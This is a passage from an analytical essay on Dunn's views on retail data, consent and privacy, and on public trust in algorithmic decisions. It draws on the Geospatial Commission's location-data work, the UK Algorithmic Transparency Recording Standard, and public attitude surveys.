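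The two statements are consistent if "preserving" means reducing the risk to a known level. In 2019 Dunn denied only that anonymity could protect people "totally", and differential privacy doesn't promise that. But the post leaves out her earlier point about rules, which these techniques don't replace. An insurer could train a model on shopping records without exposing any shopper, then use it to charge higher premiums to people who buy a lot of salt. Dunn's question about insurers would still apply even if the training data stayed private.

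### Cambridge Analytica and Starcount

Dunn has explained the need for rules by contrasting what we can do with what we should do. In 2019 she was asked about Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy that obtained data on millions of Facebook users through a personality quiz, mostly without their knowledge. She called it a "good idea, done in completely the wrong way by breaking all the rules". She added that we are no longer constrained by what we can do, so we must be constrained by what we should and shouldn't do. In 2023 she wrote that the question is less "can we" than "should we", and "if so 'how'?"

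Taken alone, Dunn's verdict on Cambridge Analytica is a criticism only of the method. It covers "how" but not "should we", the question she puts first in her later version. By that verdict, there would be nothing to object to if every user had agreed, including the friends of those who took the quiz. Yet many people would still object to a campaign that used psychological profiles to play on voters' fears, because of what it does to an election. A Facebook user can't consent to that on behalf of other voters.

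Dunn probably didn't mean to approve of that. She said in the same answer that "it's all in the intention", and later in the interview she worried about algorithms that filter political campaigns and "the insurance we're offered". She never said what the good idea was. It may have been that social media shows what people care about, the idea her own business was based on at the time.

That business, Starcount, may not have met her standard. She was its chief executive when she called for permission at the Science Museum. According to the Oxford Internet Institute, Starcount tracked 1.7 billion people, and it is hard to see how any company could have asked each of them for permission. Fans who follow a singer publicly let other fans see that they do, but analysing who else they follow in order to advise companies is a secondary use of that information.

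Dunn's standard in 2016 was permission, but her best defence of Starcount would rely on aggregation and public visibility. She could say that it studied groups of fans, much as Acorn studied neighbourhoods, and used only what people had made public. If so, the risk to any one fan was small. In 2019 she and Humby still hoped to work with social media, telephone and bank data, and she singled out credit card records, in which four purchases can identify a person.

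### Consent to uses nobody foresaw

Many privacy scholars would say that permission could never be enough to protect people. Daniel Solove, an American law professor, argues that people deal with too many organisations to manage their privacy with each one, and that much of the harm comes from combining pieces of data that seemed harmless when people gave them away. Nobody buying soup in 1995, for example, could have weighed the chance that the purchase would one day affect a relative's car insurance. In 2021, while Dunn was interim chair, the CDEI consulted more than 80 experts on recruitment, education and transport. The CDEI's *AI Barometer 2021* lists the failure of consent mechanisms to give people meaningful control over their data among the top risks in every sector.

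Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, offers a different test, contextual integrity, under which information flows properly when it follows the norms of the setting it came from, including who receives it and on what terms. A patient expects her doctor to tell a specialist about her symptoms without asking her to sign a new form each time, but would be appalled if he told her employer. By this test, giving grocery records to an insurer is a problem because shoppers don't expect an insurer to use their purchases to assess their driving, and ticking a box at sign-up does little to change that.

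Dunn could reply that people don't have to foresee a use when they hand over their data, as long as someone asks them before that use begins. The women in the cancer study had already bought their indigestion tablets when the researchers approached them, and they could still give informed permission for the new use. Tesco can now take such permission through a customer's account, so it would be hard to argue that asking is impractical for a salt warning.

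This answers the problem of foresight but not Solove's point about numbers, because people who receive a request every week will soon agree to everything without reading. It also doesn't cover what companies can infer about someone from other people's data. The researchers in the new cancer study intend to monitor only people who consent, according to Rey in *Researchers to use retail loyalty card data to identify early signs*. But if they find a pattern of purchases that suggests cancer, a retailer could look for it in the records of customers who never volunteered.

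So Dunn needs her 2019 position as well as her 2016 one. Rules would forbid some uses of data whatever people had signed, and allow routine uses without a form. Consent would then be needed only for the few new uses that matter enough to ask about. Nissenbaum's test could help to sort the uses. The drawback is that permission would no longer be the main protection in Dunn's argument. Shoppers would depend on whoever writes the rules. In 2019 Dunn gave that job to government, while admitting that she was "no expert on government or politics".

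## Transparency and public trust in algorithmic and AI decisions

Dunn looked to government for rules on data in 2019. By 2022 she was signing government papers on the subject, including the Geospatial Commission's *Building public confidence in location data*, a guide for any organisation that uses data about where people and things are. She wrote in its foreword that location data would bring major benefits "provided we retain the public's trust in its use". Organisations therefore had to be transparent and ensure the benefits were "clearly stated and adhered to".

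Requiring a company to state a benefit and keep to it restricts its use of data less than it seems to. Suppose an app records drivers' movements to warn them of traffic jams, and its owner also sells the records to an insurer. If the warnings work, the company has met that requirement. Dunn's call for transparency means it should disclose the sale, but nothing in the foreword clearly forbids selling the records.

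The foreword also sets out three values, which the Commission calls the ABC of ethical use. Accountability means managing the data responsibly. Bias means acknowledging that the use of location data may be biased. Clarity means explaining the uses and benefits so that everyone understands them. The Commission is stricter in the body of the paper, where it wants organisations to reduce bias as well as acknowledge it, and to be able to show that they comply with their duties. It also suggests letting people review the location data a company has gathered about them and decide what the company may use and what it must delete.

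The Commission compares this transparency to food packaging. A manufacturer works out what is in the biscuits and prints it on the packet, so shoppers can choose sensibly without being dietitians. The comparison is good, but a label is useful only because somebody else can test the biscuits and punish a manufacturer who lies. The Commission partly admits this when it calls clarity "redundant" unless organisations first deal with accountability and bias.

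### What the public asked for

The paper drew on a public dialogue held in 2021, in which 85 people took part in four online workshops and heard from data scientists, academics and industry experts. The organisers also ran focus groups with people whom location data might affect in particular ways, including refugees and women who had experienced abuse. According to the Geospatial Commission's *Public dialogue on location data ethics* (2022), participants wanted four things:

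- an intention to benefit society
- accountability, with consequences for misuse
- information they could understand
- "agency", meaning real choices about how organisations use their data

Dunn's foreword covers the first three, at least loosely, but doesn't mention choice or consent, which is surprising because she had called for permission in 2016. The body of the paper does discuss choice, but mostly as something organisations "could" offer if they wanted to go further.

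Participants became more favourable to the use of location data as they learned more. Just over half thought it was positive for society before the first workshop, and three quarters thought so after the third. The share who thought it was positive for them personally rose from a third to over half. The Commission concludes that explaining the benefits builds support. But the workshops had no comparison group, and few people will spend several sessions questioning experts about location data. The workshops are therefore evidence that people can become more favourable to data use after a long discussion, but weaker evidence that a clearer privacy notice would persuade them.

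The Commission also wrote that public benefit may be necessary for support but is "not sufficient" alone, and it reported the same resignation that Turow found among American shoppers. Some participants worried about companies making profits out of proportion to the good they did, a complaint that a supermarket can't answer just by pointing to its vouchers.

### The algorithmic transparency standard

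In her 2023 farewell post, Dunn praised the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a template the CDEI and the Cabinet Office designed for public bodies. Each record covers one tool and has two tiers. Tier 1 is a plain-language summary for the public and Tier 2 gives details for experts, according to the Universidad de los Andes' *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard -ATRS-*. The details include what data the developers used, how the tool works and whether it is on trial, in use or retired.

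The UK government made algorithmic transparency records compulsory for central government in February 2024, though it didn't publish the exact scope until that December. The *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) requires departments and public-facing agencies to publish a record for any tool that significantly influences decisions affecting people or interacts directly with the public. A program that scores benefit claimants needs a record, as does a chatbot on a government website, but a model that forecasts total demand for a service does not. Departments can leave out whatever they could withhold under freedom of information law, and in rare cases they can keep a tool's existence secret.

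By April 2026 public bodies had published 125 records, according to *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site. Departments had also kept a promise to publish records by the end of 2025 for all the relevant tools they had identified by that March. This is real progress, but the promise didn't cover their agencies or any tools the departments had failed to identify. Local councils are only encouraged to publish records. Private companies have no duty to do so, which means Tesco Insurance doesn't have to publish a record of how it turns shopping habits into discounts. Dunn noted in 2023, however, that some companies were thinking of copying the standard.

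The two tiers came from research the CDEI commissioned while designing the standard. BritainThinks' *Complete transparency, complete simplicity* (2021) describes four weeks of online tasks and discussions with 36 people, 32 of whom finished. They considered algorithms that checked parked cars, decided where to send police officers, and chose which job applicants to interview. Many had never heard the word "algorithm" before the study. They soon wanted to know everything, then realised they would never read it all, and settled on a short summary with the details available elsewhere.

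Participants wanted the summary to reach people without their having to look for it. For risky uses such as recruitment, they expected the organisation to tell those affected, before or when they encountered the algorithm, what it did, why it was used and whom to ask about it. The government's policy kept the division between simple and detailed information, but it requires only that the record go on a website, not that anyone be told. BritainThinks had warned that publication alone was unlikely to have much effect on trust, since few people would know to look, and that signs or letters would probably do more. A study of 32 people can't measure that effect, but it is hard to see how a web page could affect the trust of people who don't know about it.

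Information didn't always increase trust. One participant, whom BritainThinks calls Randeep, gave the recruitment algorithm 2 out of 10 for trust at the start and 1 out of 10 at the end. He still thought that computers were good for many things, but that "this is not one of them".

### O'Neill's objection

In the view of the British philosopher Onora O'Neill, a fall in trust like Randeep's needn't be a failure. In her 2002 BBC Reith Lectures, she argued that deception damages trust, and that openness reduces secrecy but may do little to prevent deception. Openness can even encourage deception, because people who know strangers will read their words may write more evasively. In later talks, she said the aim should be well-placed trust, which means trusting people who deserve it and refusing to trust those who don't.

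The amount of trust the standard creates is a poor measure of its success, although Dunn's post commends it for "helping to build trust". A department could fill in every field of a record for a hiring tool that doesn't work. Reading that record should lower applicants' trust in the tool, and the record makes things worse if it raises that trust. A better measure would be how many bad tools somebody catches by reading the records. Several BritainThinks participants expected journalists and researchers to read the records for them, so Tier 2 has a purpose even if the public never opens it.

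Dunn came closer to O'Neill's position in another foreword, to the CDEI's *Public attitudes to data and AI* (2022). She wrote that without "justified trust" people may be wary of joining data-sharing schemes, which could make the data unrepresentative and the results unfair. She also called low trust a barrier to innovation. This is her clearest signed statement that access to data depends on trust, though it too appeared in an official text.

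### Benefits, rules and who holds the data

According to the CDEI's *Trustworthy data governance will unlock innovation, research suggests*, the best predictor of support for using more digital technology during the pandemic was a belief that "the right rules and regulations are in place". This belief predicted support substantially better than age, worry about the pandemic or belief that the technology would be effective, even after the analysts controlled for the other factors. The findings come from six surveys between June and December 2020, in which the polling company Deltapoll asked 12,113 people the same questions about digital technology and Covid-19.

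This counts against any version of Dunn's argument in which trust depends mainly on visible benefit. It fits her own comment on the poll, that the country needed the right governance to unlock the opportunities. Her fourth premise, that trust needs permission, knowledge and benefit, should therefore include rules that people believe in. But the poll shows only a correlation, and people who trust the government in general may both assume that its rules are good and welcome its technology. People may also believe in rules without being able to use them. In the same poll, 45 per cent didn't know where to raise concerns about an organisation's use of digital technology.

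The survey for which Dunn wrote her second foreword has continued since the CDEI was renamed. The fourth wave, *Public attitudes to data and AI* (2024), from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), surveyed 4,947 adults online in the summer of 2024. In one experiment, people chose between pairs of imaginary data-sharing schemes that differed in who shared the data, who received it, its purpose and the safeguards that applied. This allowed analysts to work out how much each feature influenced the choice.

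| Feature of the scheme | Share of influence on people's choices |
|---|---|
| Organisation receiving the data | 39% |
| Organisation sharing the data | 33–34% |
| Safeguards | 15% |
| Purpose | 12% |

People favoured schemes that involved the NHS and avoided those with big technology companies. A promise of full transparency about how organisations would use the data made no difference. Letting the public decide whether to allow certain uses helped slightly.

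The small influence of safeguards in the experiment need not contradict the 2020 poll. The poll compared people who believed in the rules with people who didn't, while the experiment added particular safeguards to particular schemes. Someone who trusts the NHS may already assume that it follows good rules, so one more may make little difference to them. The low figure for purpose is also limited evidence against Dunn's view, because DSIT described the purposes in vague terms, such as measuring the quality of an organisation's work, and admits that more specific ones might have mattered more.

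The experiment provides even less evidence about attitudes to anonymity. Each person saw only anonymous schemes or only identifiable ones, and had to choose one from each pair, so nobody could reject identifiable data altogether. When YouGov asked people directly, in a poll for the Geospatial Commission, 14 per cent thought it acceptable to collect location data that identified them, compared with 56 per cent if it didn't.

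A newer survey is harder to reconcile with Dunn's third premise, that access to data depends on trust. DSIT (2026) questioned 30,698 people between November 2025 and March 2026. Only 27 per cent trusted high street retailers and supermarkets to keep personal data safe, compared with 35 per cent for big technology companies and 73 per cent for the NHS. Yet nearly all the grocery shoppers in the CMA's survey belonged to a supermarket loyalty scheme. Unless the two surveys reached very different people, most members give their data to a kind of company they don't trust to protect it.

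Safety from hackers is only one part of trust, since a shopper might think Tesco honest but careless. Thefts of customer data from Marks & Spencer and the Co-op in 2025 may also have lowered the figure. Even so, supermarkets have kept their supply of data without much public trust in their security, probably because refusing a card now costs shoppers so much.

Dunn's point about unrepresentative data is a better reason to worry about distrust. A scheme can keep most of its members and still lose the people on whom it has the least data. In 2024, 76 per cent of DSIT's online sample trusted academic researchers, compared with 42 per cent of a separate telephone sample of people who rarely use digital technology. If those people stay out of medical research, the results will apply less well to them, however many others join.

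### From shopping offers to algorithmic decisions

Dunn's worries about algorithms began with what people don't see. In 2019 she told Archives of IT that schools and social media filter the information girls receive, "not because anybody's trying to be bad, it just is". She compared this to political campaigns, and to offers or insurance that people get "because of something deep in an algorithm". Her verdict on Cambridge Analytica was based on intention, but her remark about girls goes further, since it means a system can treat people unfairly even though everyone who built it meant well.

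By 2023 Dunn was applying the same concern to recruitment. The CDEI was working with the Recruitment and Employment Confederation, a trade body, on guidance on using AI in hiring, and she wrote that AI could be "transformational" but that employers needed to limit bias. In early 2025, returning to retail, she told Pinsent Masons that companies with dull data of their own were hoping AI trained on public data would save them, although such data only describes the past. She also had "a horror" of retailers using AI merely to sort customers by whether they buy at 10, 30 or 50 per cent off.

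These warnings were to businesses about wasting money, but the point about old data matters more in recruitment. A shop that relies on past sales may order too many coats, whereas a model trained on an employer's past appointments may favour people like those already appointed. If they were mostly men, the model may score women lower even though nobody programmed it to.

How far does experience with loyalty cards carry over? When Archives of IT asked about her mistakes, Dunn recalled sending meat coupons to vegetarians and alcohol promotions to people who didn't drink. A vegetarian who gets a coupon for sausages can see the mistake and throw the coupon away, and the shop can learn from the fact that she never uses it. She still gets her other vouchers, and she can leave the scheme if the shop keeps making such mistakes.

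If a program wrongly rejects a job applicant, she loses a salary and gets nothing in return for her data. She may not know that a program was involved or that it made a mistake. The employer doesn't find out either, because it never sees how well she would have done the job, so the error can go on for years. She can't opt out as she could with a loyalty card, except by not applying, and other employers may use the same software. Data protection law gives people some rights to challenge important decisions that a computer makes alone, but in research for the CDEI, 68 per cent of people said they wouldn't know whom to complain to about an unfair automated decision on a job application.

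Some marketing is more like the job application than the sausages. A wine voucher could seriously harm a recovering alcoholic. A family that never receives the best offers is no more likely to notice than a girl who never sees an advertisement for an engineering course. Insurance falls in between, because customers can see the price and compare it with others, but cannot see how their grocery purchases affected it.

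Retailers usually test an algorithm by whether customers respond, but that test would miss the worst mistakes in hiring. Finding those mistakes means comparing how often a tool rejects women and men, or people of different ethnic groups, and checking whether the differences are justified. This requires more personal data, which people seem fairly willing to provide. In 2022 the CDEI found that 69 per cent would be comfortable sharing their ethnicity to test whether a system was fair, and 68 per cent their gender. Among people with very low digital familiarity, the figures were 47 per cent for ethnicity and 55 per cent for gender, so the checks could be least reliable for those who already have the most trouble with online applications.
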